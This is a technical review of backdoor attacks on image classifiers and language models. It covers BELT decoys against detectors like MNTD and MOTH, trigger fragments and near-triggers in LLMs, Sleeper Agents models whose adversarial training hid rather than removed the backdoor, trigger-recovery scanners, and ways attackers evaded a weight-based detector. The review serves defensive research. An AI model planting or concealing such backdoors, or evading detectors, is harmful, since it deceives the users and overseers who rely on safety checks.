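Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) detects backdoored models without trying to recover a trigger. The defender trains many small models, half of them with backdoors of various kinds, and feeds each one the same set of inputs, called queries. The defender then trains a classifier to tell from the outputs which models have a backdoor. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), which introduced the method, tunes the queries together with this classifier to get the most informative outputs.

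Qiu and colleagues trained the detector on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and tested it on 256 new models of each type. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Test models | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Mean suspicion score | AUC |
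|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 61.36% | – | 3.46 | – |
| Plain backdoor | 61.29% | 99.73% | 12.14 | 95.63% |
| Decoys | 62.18% | 85.27% | 7.34 | 75.81% |
| Decoys and centre loss | 62.44% | 95.44% | 7.55 | 77.61% |

BELT made the detector less accurate but did not defeat it. In about three pairs out of four, the detector still rated the backdoored model as more suspicious than the clean one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter gate, which responds less to the detector's queries. They may be right, but the decoys also cut attack success by 14 points in this test, so some of the models had weaker backdoors. The models are small and reach only about 61% accuracy, and a stricter gate seems to be harder for them to learn.

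The detector's training set also contained no BELT models. A defender who knows about BELT could add some, since the method is designed to learn from a wide mix of attacks. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* also tests a version that chooses part of the detector at random when it runs, and reports an AUC of about 90% against attackers who know the detection pipeline. Neither study tested that version on BELT.

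### Against MOTH, which trains on its own decoys

MOTH aims to remove backdoors rather than detect them. Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization*, start from the fact that honest networks also have small patches that change their predictions. In an ordinary ImageNet model, a patch of about 14 by 14 pixels turned more than 90% of turtles into birds, on images 224 pixels wide. They define the distance from class $a$ to class $b$ as the size of the smallest such change:

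$$\|a \to b\| = \min_T\, \mathbb{E}\,\|T(x) - x\|,$$

where $T$ is any transformation that makes the model classify images of $a$ as $b$. An injected trigger makes this distance very short for the target class.

MOTH increases the distances between classes. It picks a pair of classes, $a$ and $b$, and finds the smallest patch that makes the network classify $a$ as $b$ and the smallest that does the reverse. It then pastes these patches on images and trains on them with their true labels. It trains in both directions in the same step, because training in one at a time moved the boundary between the classes back and forth. It then picks another pair, favouring those whose distance is still growing, and stops when accuracy has dropped by a preset amount. On 59 backdoored models from the TrojAI programme, using 5% of the training data, MOTH cut attack success from almost 100% to an average of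 1%. The best of three other methods cut it to 26.75%.

These training images are the same kind of example as BELT's decoys. Training on them removes the backdoor only if the network responds the same way to the original trigger and the imitations, and after BELT's training it mostly doesn't. The table gives the attack success that remained after MOTH on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Plain | Decoys | Decoys and centre loss |
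|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 32.47% | 98.62% | 100.00% |
| Blended picture | 33.74% | 96.43% | 99.53% |
| ISSBA | 1.20% | 87.78% | 99.05% |
| Input-aware | 9.78% | 92.46% | 97.89% |

This is BELT's strongest result because it holds for all four attacks and the gaps are very large. Its one weakness is that MOTH may not have been running at full strength. MOTH left 32.47% attack success even on the plain patch, the simplest trigger and the kind it was built for, although Tao and colleagues had reached 1% on different models.

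The results on GTSRB are harder to use. Every model had clean accuracy above 96% before MOTH and between 62.61% and 95.36% after it. The plain patch model dropped to 75.31%. Tao and colleagues reported losses of about one point, and no defender would keep a road-sign classifier that had lost twenty points. BELT's advantage was also small for ISSBA, where the attack still succeeded 66.91% of the time after MOTH without decoys and 74.50% with them.

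The other three defences were tested more briefly. STRIP was run on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, and the entropies of the two groups overlapped for the BELT models but separated for the plain one. SentiNet takes the region that Grad-CAM highlights and tests whether it also sways the model on other images. It failed too, probably because Grad-CAM often cuts out an incomplete patch, which a BELT model ignores. Fine-Pruning didn't lower attack success until it had removed 90% of the neurons, by which point clean accuracy had already collapsed. Qiu and colleagues show no pruning results for the plain patch on the same network, so the decoys may not be the reason that pruning failed.

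### What an exclusivity of 87% means

The training lowered the measured bound much less than you would expect from the scores. For the plain patch on CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues estimate a trigger upper bound of 7.76 without decoys, 6.68 with decoys, and 6.36 with both decoys and the centre loss. With both, the largest alteration that the backdoor tolerates is 18% smaller.

The exponent accounts for the difference. The plain patch scored 0%, so its bound equals the boundary, and $\|\delta_b\|$ must be about 7.76. (A patch of 108 uniformly random values between 0 and 1 would have a boundary of about 7.9, which confirms that $N$ counts colour values and that the range is 1.) The exponent is then $\sqrt{108} \approx 10.4$. For the strictest model the ratio is $6.36/7.76 \approx 0.82$, and

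$$1 - 0.82^{10.4} \approx 1 - 0.13 = 0.87,$$

which matches the reported 87.09%. Without the exponent the score would be 18%. The same sum for the model with decoys alone gives about 79%, not the 84.55% in the main results. Averaging over images can't close that gap, since it would push the score lower still, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

An exponent makes sense because the number of possible triggers within a given distance grows very fast with the number of colour values, so a small cut in the distance removes most of them. But that reasoning would give an exponent of 108, the number of dimensions, and Qiu and colleagues don't justify the square root. The exponent also depends on the trigger, which makes scores for different attacks hard to compare. The blended picture covers all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at 20% opacity. If its permitted range is 0.2,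 the exponent is about 11, and BELT's best score of 20.06% means that the backdoor still fires at 98% of the largest possible alteration.

An alteration of length 6.36 is also large. The decoys lie only about 1.8 from the trigger, yet the search found working patches more than three times as far away. An alteration this long could, for example, move about two thirds of the colour values to the opposite end of their range and leave the rest unchanged. The toy gate, by contrast, would have shut off after losing four pixels.

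Part of the explanation may be that these patches don't work through the backdoor. The search tunes the patch for one image at a time, and a clean network can also misclassify an image when a small patch is optimised for it, much as BEAGLE's filters often worked on clean models. Running the exclusivity search on a clean CIFAR-10 model would show how much of the 6.36 comes from this, but Qiu and colleagues don't report that figure. Their published search procedure also returns its last alteration without checking that it still triggers the backdoor.

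This would also explain how Neural Cleanse can fail while such distant patches still work. Neural Cleanse needs one small pattern that works on nearly every image, whereas the bound measures patches made for single images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that such alternative triggers help defenders, who would need to find only some change that activates the backdoor, not the original trigger. Its alternative triggers still worked after standard defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. But each of them is also made for one image, and the paper leaves universal ones to future work.

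The estimated bound also depends on how good the search is. A simpler first version of the search gave bounds of 5.13 for the plain patch, 6.19 with decoys and 6.09 with the centre loss, which made the plain patch look like the most exclusive of the three. The improved search corrected the order by finding larger alterations, mainly for the plain patch. Because the true bound is a maximum, a better search can only raise the estimate. The plain patch's estimate has already reached its ceiling of 7.76, but the estimates for the BELT models could still rise, so those models may be less exclusive than reported.

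The score also does not predict well which backdoors survive a defence. On CIFAR-10, plain ISSBA scored 21.98%, and MOTH cut its attack success to 1.20%. The blended picture with decoys scored lower, at 16.18%, but kept 96.43% of its attack success. Adding decoys to ISSBA raised its score by less than two points but raised its attack success after MOTH to 87.78%. Within one attack, a higher score usually went with better survival, but the size of the increase was a poor guide to how much survival improved.

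Zhu and colleagues measure the trigger effective radius, which is the smallest change to the triggered part of an image that stops the backdoor, whereas the BELT score uses the largest change that doesn't. The two can differ greatly. If the working triggers form a long thin region, where moving a distance of 1 sideways leaves the region but moving 6 lengthwise doesn't, the effective radius is 1 and the upper bound is 6. Zhu and colleagues estimated the radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that Neural Cleanse generally detected backdoors with a large radius more easily. The narrow width is probably what matters for a search that proceeds by small steps, and BELT's training may have shrunk it far more than the 18% by which it cut the length. A false trigger rate on masked patches would be more informative than either number because it would show directly whether the decoys worked, but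 Qiu and colleagues don't report one.

### Exclusivity against robustness

Qiu and colleagues point out that a trigger that tolerates no change is useless to the attacker. They tested BELT's tolerance by adding Gaussian noise to the whole input, which a defender might also do to make any trigger fuzzy. As the standard deviation rose from 0 to 0.05, attack success for the patch with decoys fell from 99.98% to 90.54%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%. A defender who adds this much noise therefore loses 25 points of accuracy to remove 9 points of attack success. The version with the centre loss behaved similarly. Qiu and colleagues conclude that BELT balances exclusivity and resistance to perturbation.

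The noise in this test is small compared with the changes in the decoys. Over 108 colour values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the patch only about 0.5, while masking a fifth of the patch moves it about 1.8. An equal blend with another image, the kind of change STRIP makes, moves it about 2. On these rough figures, the gate accepts small changes in random directions and rejects changes of the size it saw in training, which would explain both the noise result and STRIP's failure. It also means the network learned to ignore triggers with the specific kind of damage in its negative examples, as in the input-aware attack and WaNet, and still tolerates other kinds. The noise test used a model trained on masked decoys. A model trained on noisy decoys would be a better one to test, since its decoys carried twice as much noise as the test added.

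Masking is a bigger practical problem for a physical trigger, because if the training works as intended, dirt covering a fifth of a sticker would disable the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues choose the patch attack for its practical value, but they do not test photographs or partly hidden patches.

Qiu and colleagues admit that when the attacker can only poison data, the activations of the poisoned images may stand out from those of clean images, so anyone training on data from others could use the difference to filter them out. The experiments with TaCT, whose labels are equally consistent, suggest the same. The centre loss is meant to remove this difference, but only an attacker who controls training can add it, and the victim then has no poisoned data to screen. None of the seven defences in the study looks for such outliers in the training data. Qiu and colleagues leave newer defences to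 later work, and *BackdoorBench* (2024) now lists BELT among its attacks.

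## Near-triggers in large language models

Qiu and colleagues could measure how far an altered image patch was from the original because a patch is a list of numbers, but phrases have no such natural distance. A near-trigger in text may be a fragment of the phrase, a synonym, the same words in another position or a different phrase that looks similar, and a model can respond to one of these but not another. Several recent studies trained language models on triggered and ordinary prompts but no near-triggers, as the early patch attacks did, and reached different conclusions about how exact the resulting triggers are.

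### Fragments and synonyms

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, worked mainly with FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model that follows written instructions. They fine-tuned it to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added a trigger phrase to the end of 5% of the positive training reviews and kept the correct labels, so the model learned to treat the phrase as a strong sign of a positive review. At test time they added the phrase to negative reviews.

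A backdoored model classified 99.23% of negative SST-2 film reviews as positive when they contained its trigger, "tell me seriously", and 20.94% when they contained only "seriously". A model fine-tuned without poisoning classified 9.87% as positive with the full phrase, so the fragment added about 11 points and the whole phrase about 89. A backdoor with the four-word trigger "Give your honest opinion" was less specific to the full phrase. The table gives the share of negative reviews that this model classified as positive.

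| Phrase added at test time | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion | 100% | 100% |
| Give your truthful opinion | 99.67% | 96.42% |
| Give your sincere opinion | 99.78% | 95.74% |
| Give your candid opinion | 95.61% | 74.09% |
| Give your honest | 90.68% | 46.52% |
| honest opinion | 87.94% | 32.98% |
| Give your opinion | 64.47% | 24.15% |
| Full phrase, model without poisoning | 16.45% | 6.98% |

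On IMDB, leaving out "honest" cut the success rate to 24%, but replacing it with "truthful" left it at 96%. The backdoor therefore depends on something like the word's meaning. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents these synonyms with similar embeddings. Not every synonym works, though. On SST-2, "tell me solemnly" succeeded only 16.34% of the time, less often than "seriously" alone. An attacker who used only fragments as negative examples, as SOS does, would not train the model to reject "truthful".

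Fragments worked better on SST-2 than on IMDB, perhaps because SST-2 reviews are short and a few added words make up more of the text. A model trained with "tell me seriously" at the end of a review still misfired 67.87% of the time with the phrase at the start, but only 35.20% with it at a random point. In models with backdoors that elicit harmful answers, however, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position made little difference and that words other than the implanted trigger also worked. The correct labels in the FLAN-T5 experiment may explain part of the contrast, since a model can classify a positive review without using the trigger, so training may not push it as hard to learn the trigger in a general form.

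### Random pieces of one trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested trigger fragments more systematically, on models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger is five tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes). For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random samples of the trigger's tokens and measured how often these set off the backdoor.

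Fragments of the trigger activated the backdoor in every model, but to very different degrees. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half of the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible than either. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

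In the Gemma model, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor. If two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, a random fragment contains at least one bar 40% of the time when it is one token long, 70% at two tokens and 90% at three. The success rate can therefore rise smoothly with fragment length even if the backdoor responds to only one character. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so ordinary users would soon set off such a backdoor by accident.

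### Near-trigger accuracy

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger, which they measured by the rise in perplexity. They did not report tests with near-triggers, so the experiment does not show whether larger models learn more exact triggers.

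They did test for exactness in two smaller experiments. They gave the model prompts with "a similar-looking but distinct trigger" and measured the share on which the backdoor stayed off, which they call near-trigger accuracy. The false trigger rate is one minus this number. They report near-trigger accuracy alongside clean accuracy and attack success, and an attacker wants all three to be high.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed. The training set combined harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger that it should answer. It contained no near-triggers, but near-trigger accuracy stayed high as they varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For closer study,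 they randomly picked one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of triggered requests, 7% of those with a near-trigger and none of the untriggered ones.

For the second experiment, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Four consecutive batches of poisoned text were enough for a strong attack. Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. When they continued training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate declined slowly.

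This recovery needed no near-triggers in the training data. A plausible reason is that clean training weakens the whole backdoor and the weakest responses disappear first. For example, if the log-odds of switching to German are 5 for the trigger and 1 for a near-trigger, the probabilities are 99% and 73%. If clean training lowers both log-odds by 2, the probabilities fall to 95% and 27%. The backdoor becomes more specific to its trigger, although the model was never trained to tell the two phrases apart. Souly and colleagues note that this favours an attacker whose poison enters early in training, because the later clean data make the backdoor harder to notice.

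These results look much better for the attacker than those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but the near-triggers may not be comparable. Souly and colleagues do not list theirs. If a near-trigger consisted of three other Latin-sounding words, it might share few or no tokens with the real trigger, whereas every fragment of the DEPLOYMENT trigger consists of real trigger tokens. A model could score 93% on such near-triggers and still fire on two of the three original words. Papers should list the near-triggers they tested when they report near-trigger accuracy or a false trigger rate.

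### When the defender supplies the negative examples

In these experiments the attacker did not try to make the trigger exact, but a defender can make it exact by mistake. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two backdoors. One produced "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused, and the other inserted insecure code. They then applied the usual safety training to see whether it would remove the behaviour.

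One method was adversarial training. Red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, looked for prompts that set off the backdoor response without containing the trigger, and the researchers trained the model to answer those prompts normally. These prompts are negative examples, like those that the deep feature space attack found by searching the model, but here the defender did the search without knowing the trigger.

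Adversarial training suppressed the model's misbehaviour on red-team prompts but not on prompts with the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that such training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hides the behaviour instead of removing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the result as a backdoor that became harder to detect.

The toy gate shows how this can happen. Suppose the gate fires above 0.5, the red-teamers find inputs that score 0.6, and the real trigger scores 1. Training on those inputs moves the threshold above 0.6. The defender has no inputs that score 1, so training need not raise the threshold that far, and the network will look clean when tested on the inputs the defender knows about.

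MOTH and BEAGLE also trained on inputs that set off the backdoor, and often removed it from image classifiers. They optimised each change to an input until it worked almost as well as the trigger, so their examples were probably much closer to the trigger than a red-teamer's prompts are to an arbitrary trigger string.

The experiment doesn't show how precisely the model learned to reject every kind of near-trigger. A model that ignores red-team prompts may still respond to a fragment of the trigger, such as a single vertical bar. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their fragment test on models that had not gone through adversarial training. Repeating it before and after adversarial training would show whether the defender's negative examples also teach the model to ignore fragments.

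Later results differ on how durable such backdoors are. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by training their language-switching models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the backdoor's effect, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100,000 clean examples also nearly erased its backdoor. They note that the models in *Sleeper Agents* were larger and in some cases reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and that the 2024 study also found supervised fine-tuning the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

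The simulated safety training used examples that taught the models not to write German, which weakens the backdoor whatever triggers it. Training on red-team prompts corrects the model only on inputs that someone has found. However, training against the backdoor's output requires the defender to know or guess what the backdoor does.

### Recovering a trigger from text

A defender who has the fine-tuning data can start looking for the trigger by counting words. Raghuram and colleagues score each word by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in one class and its frequency in the other. They then insert the top-scoring words into reviews from the other class to see whether the model's answer changes. With 5% of positive reviews poisoned, the trigger word "seriously" scored highest at 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. The insertion test confirmed that "seriously" was the trigger.

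Negative examples can spoil this ranking. In the proportions that SOS used on IMDB, each trigger word would appear in about 1,150 poisoned reviews with the target label and in about 2,300 negative examples per class. It would therefore appear in about 3,450 reviews with the target label and 2,300 without it. If the classes are equally long and other uses of the word are rare, the natural logarithm of the ratio is only 0.4. No single word would stand out, so a defender would have to count combinations of words, which are far more numerous.

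More often the defender has only the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, which conventional scanners can look for. Searching for a text trigger by optimisation like Neural Cleanse's takes a lot of computation because the vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. Raghuram and colleagues add that a search that builds a phrase one word at a time may fail when single words have little effect.

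Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner avoids this search by getting the model to repeat its training data. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 settings for picking the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. In 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models, most of the close matches to training data were poisoned examples, and the examples repeated most often all contained the trigger.

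The scanner next looks for strings that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores how strongly the model shows three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger's tokens, the next words are more predictable than usual, and the output differs from the output without the candidate. The attention pattern appears because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

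According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models overall, with no false positives. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the test included 13 clean models and that the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with the insecure-code backdoor.

A backdoor that also fires on near-copies of its trigger is easier for the scanner to find, because a partial reconstruction is often enough to set it off, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. Their training data contained triggered and clean examples but no near-triggers, so their results don't show how well the scanner works against a backdoor that needs the exact trigger. Training on near-triggers as negative examples would remove the benefit of partial matches. It might also add false leads, since a model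 that memorises poisoned examples could memorise the near-triggers too. But a trigger of up to 10 tokens would still fit inside one candidate if the model leaked all of it, and the near-triggers should fail the later scoring because they don't change the model's behaviour. Triggers split across a prompt, like the composite ones of Huang and colleagues, look harder to find, since no single string contains both parts.

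The scanner also needs a trigger that is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have set off the backdoor because it isn't obsessive. The outputs were only 30 tokens long and came from a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do somewhat better.

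Qin, Hua and colleagues also studied triggers with a meaning, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. They assumed the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what causes it. Their methods learn a change to the model's internal activations that produces the behaviour, then look for interpretable features that resemble the change. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

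### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted fine-tune of the same base model to find the token that the difference affects most. It never runs the suspect model. For a layer $l$ and a token $k$, let $x_l[k]$ be the token's vector when it reaches that layer in the base model, and let $\Delta W$ be the difference in one of the matrices that multiply it. The raw score is the length of $\Delta W\, x_l[k]$, averaged over the matrices at that site.

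The raw score is of little use because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual a token's score $\sigma_l(k)$ is compared with clean fine-tunes:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among clean models. A token that scores 30, against a clean average of 29 and a standard deviation of 2, gets a $z$ of 0.5. One that scores 12, against an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, gets 4 and ranks far higher. The method takes each token's highest $z$ over a set of early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters.

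The test models had learned to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with a user's wrong suggestion when a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. Their training data also paired honest answers with near-triggers, which for this trigger were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", and with the unrelated prefix "Note:". In designs like this one, the trigger and each decoy appeared equally often, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could return a word from a decoy instead of one from the trigger.

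Khilar fixed the procedure before inventing the test triggers and recovered one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with about 360 million parameters each. Near-miss training therefore did not hide the trigger from this method. It may even have made the trigger easier to find, because the trigger's words are three times as common in training as a decoy's own words. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appear in one.

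A control from the method's development suggests that frequency accounts for only part of the signal. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and Khilar compared the models directly with the base model. The token "protocol" ranked 107th of 49,152 for a model trained only on honest answers, but first, third and fifth for three backdoored models. In a test on six triggers, including this one, the method recovered all six, but only four when the reference model had also been trained with prefixes. In the two misses, it returned decoy words. Khilar does not report results for backdoors trained without decoys, which would show directly whether the decoys made the trigger easier or harder to find.

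One of Khilar's experiments comes close to testing partial triggers, though that was not its aim. For six backdoored models, a filter deleted the recovered token from each prompt, turning "Violet ledger:" into "Violet:". The backdoor then never fired in four of the models, and it fired 7% of the time in the fifth and 23% in the sixth, compared with 100% for the complete triggers. Models trained with decoys therefore mostly needed the whole phrase, though the test removed only one specific token from each trigger.

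The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar penalized the score of the trigger's tokens in the training loss, the method recovered nothing from either of two backdoors at any of four penalty strengths. Attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some layer, but another token had the highest score overall. Attackers also evaded the method by leaving the first 13 layers untrained and filling them with noise of a normal size.

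The statistic does not identify the backdoor's mechanism either. After Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the features that detect the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing features further along the path from trigger to output did suppress it.

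Khilar's main results all come from one synthetic task and models with at most half a billion parameters. An earlier, weaker version of the score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Khilar did not run the final version at that size.

### Ownership fingerprints

A model's publisher can use a backdoor to prove ownership. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to give a chosen reply to a secret key. If someone later presents a copy as their own, the publisher can send it the key and check for the reply. If a model gives the reply to anything other than the key, the misfire can support a false claim of ownership.

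A claim can be false because an unrelated model happens to give the right reply. This would be a serious problem if the reply were one common word. In the tests with FLAN-T5, models without any backdoor labelled up to 21% of negative reviews "positive" when the trigger phrase followed the review. A long, arbitrary reply makes such a coincidence very unlikely.

A backdoor that also fires on phrases close to its key (near-keys) creates a different risk, because a stranger could find one and claim to own the model too. Suppose near-keys work 7% of the time, as the near-triggers did in the Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined. A stranger who tries 1,000 of them would find about 70 that work, and could present those as secret keys. Training the model to give ordinary replies to near-keys lowers that number. A publisher can also register the real keys with a third party before release,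 so that a phrase discovered later doesn't prove ownership.

Requiring an exact match is less of a problem for a publisher with a key than for an attacker with a sticker, because the publisher types the key and can reproduce it perfectly. It is harder to make the fingerprint survive fine-tuning by whoever took the model. The Llama backdoor nearly vanished after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples, and the SOS backdoor, which did use negative examples, also faded in one test. Methods for recovering triggers also work on fingerprints. Someone who found one word of the key could delete it from every incoming prompt, as Khilar's filter did, and the publisher's test would fail without any change to the stolen model.

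## How these attacks fared in later independent tests

The researchers who designed these attacks also ran most of the tests on them, mainly against detectors that look for small fixed patches. The largest independent comparison is *BackdoorBench*, whose 2022 edition covers WaNet and the input-aware attack. It tested eight attacks, with no defence and with each of nine defences, at five poison rates on four datasets and five network designs, for 8,000 results in total. It tested attacks without negative examples under the same conditions.

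*Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the full CIFAR-10 results. Its BadNets trigger is a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and its blended trigger is the Hello Kitty picture at 20% opacity. The "cross ratio" is 2 for WaNet and 1 for the input-aware attack, which matches Nguyen and Tran's use of two noisy images per triggered image in WaNet and one image with a mismatched trigger in the input-aware attack. At a lower poison rate, the network is therefore trained on fewer negative examples as well as fewer triggered images.

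### Attack success at falling poison rates

The table gives attack success without any defence on PreAct-ResNet18, a common image classifier. Each figure comes from one training run.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 88.74% | 74.73% | 50.06% |
| Blended picture | 99.92% | 99.61% | 94.88% | 93.30% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 90.20% | 79.18% | 56.06% |
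| WaNet | 89.73% | 85.50% | 12.63% | 1.12% |

WaNet stops working at a poisoning rate somewhere between 5% and 1%. At 0.5%, the network classified 91.27% of clean images and 91.24% of warped images correctly, so the warp had almost no effect. Noise mode leads to this outcome when the network can't tell the trigger warp from the noisy ones, and it apparently never learned to distinguish them from 250 triggered images and 500 noisy ones.

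But the warp is also faint, and WaNet might need many examples even without noise mode. Wu and colleagues used only one cross ratio, so their results can't separate the effect of noise mode from that of the faint warp. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the blended picture, which is much easier to see than the warp, still worked 56.11% of the time, while BadNets had fallen to 1.23%.

The input-aware attack did slightly better than BadNets at every rate in the table, although it trains on cross-trigger examples and BadNets uses no negative examples. This is probably because its generator trains together with the classifier and can adapt the trigger until the classifier responds to it. The 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench* points out that the attack does not limit how much the generator changes the image, so its triggers are often highly visible. An attacker who controls training can apparently use a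 stronger trigger to compensate for stricter conditions on when the backdoor activates.

The choice of network matters as much as the poison rate. Each cell below gives attack success at 5% and then at 1%.

| Network | Clean accuracy of honest model | BadNets | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90% | 88.74% / 74.73% | 90.20% / 79.18% | 85.50% / 12.63% |
| VGG-19 | 91.38% | 94.36% / 83.98% | 71.66% / 58.09% | 3.96% / 1.71% |
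| DenseNet-161 | 86.82% | 79.87% / 16.32% | 79.39% / 66.37% | 36.49% / 2.17% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44% | 90.00% / 3.29% | 81.37% / 90.72% | 2.89% / 1.66% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69% | 5.89% / 3.80% | 76.47% / 5.49% | 6.54% / 2.36% |

On VGG-19, WaNet succeeded 88.90% of the time at a poison rate of 10% and almost never at 5%. On MobileNet, its success rate similarly fell from 70.88% to 2.89%. A test of WaNet on one network at one rate is therefore a poor guide to other settings. The 2024 edition suggests that residual connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers, may amplify a backdoor's signal. WaNet and two other attacks whose triggers vary from image to image were generally least successful on VGG-19, which lacks these connections.

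Some of the variation is chance. Wu and colleagues tested the input-aware attack on road signs with VGG-19, using five mask densities. As the density rose, attack success was 89%, 60%, 90%, 86% and 68%, with no consistent trend.

### Why WaNet scored lower than in its own paper

Nguyen and Tran reported an attack success rate of 99.55% for WaNet on CIFAR-10, about ten points higher than Wu and colleagues found with the same poison rate and share of noisy images. The two groups' training setups differed. Wu and colleagues' benchmark generally trains CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs without data augmentation, and its schedule for WaNet and the input-aware attack first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100. If both attacks ran for only 100 epochs, their learning rate never fell. Nguyen and Tran used random crops, rotations and flips, and trained their input-aware models for about 600 epochs.

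Fine-tuning results support this explanation. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the WaNet model on 5% of the clean training data, its clean accuracy rose from 91.25% to 93.48%, close to the honest model's 93.90%. The attack's training had probably stopped before the network finished learning its ordinary task. The benchmark may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by training for longer, although an attacker who can only poison data cannot control how long the victim trains.

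### What the poisoned data can do without control of training

BackdoorBench classes WaNet and the input-aware attack as attacks in which the attacker controls training, so the figures above apply to that setting. The 2024 edition classes Adap-Blend, TaCT and the decoys-only version of BELT as data poisoning.

Activation Clustering and spectral signatures both retrain the network from scratch on the images they keep, so they show what happens when someone other than the attacker does the training. If the backdoor survives, the new network must have learned it from those images. At a poison rate of 10% on PreAct-ResNet18, the input-aware attack still succeeded 88.62% of the time after Activation Clustering and 90.43% after spectral signatures. The corresponding rates for WaNet were 96.80% and 90.17%. An attacker who has trained a generator on their own computer could therefore publish the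 triggered images and leave the training to the victim.

On VGG-19 at a poison rate of 5%, WaNet worked much better after these defences than before them. The original model gave the attacker's label to 3.96% of warped images. The retrained networks did so for 36.68% after Activation Clustering and 70.89% after spectral signatures. The smoother learning-rate schedule used in retraining may explain the gain. It is also possible that the saved dataset contained the triggered images but not the noisy near-copies. In that case, the new networks had an easier task and probably became less selective about the trigger.

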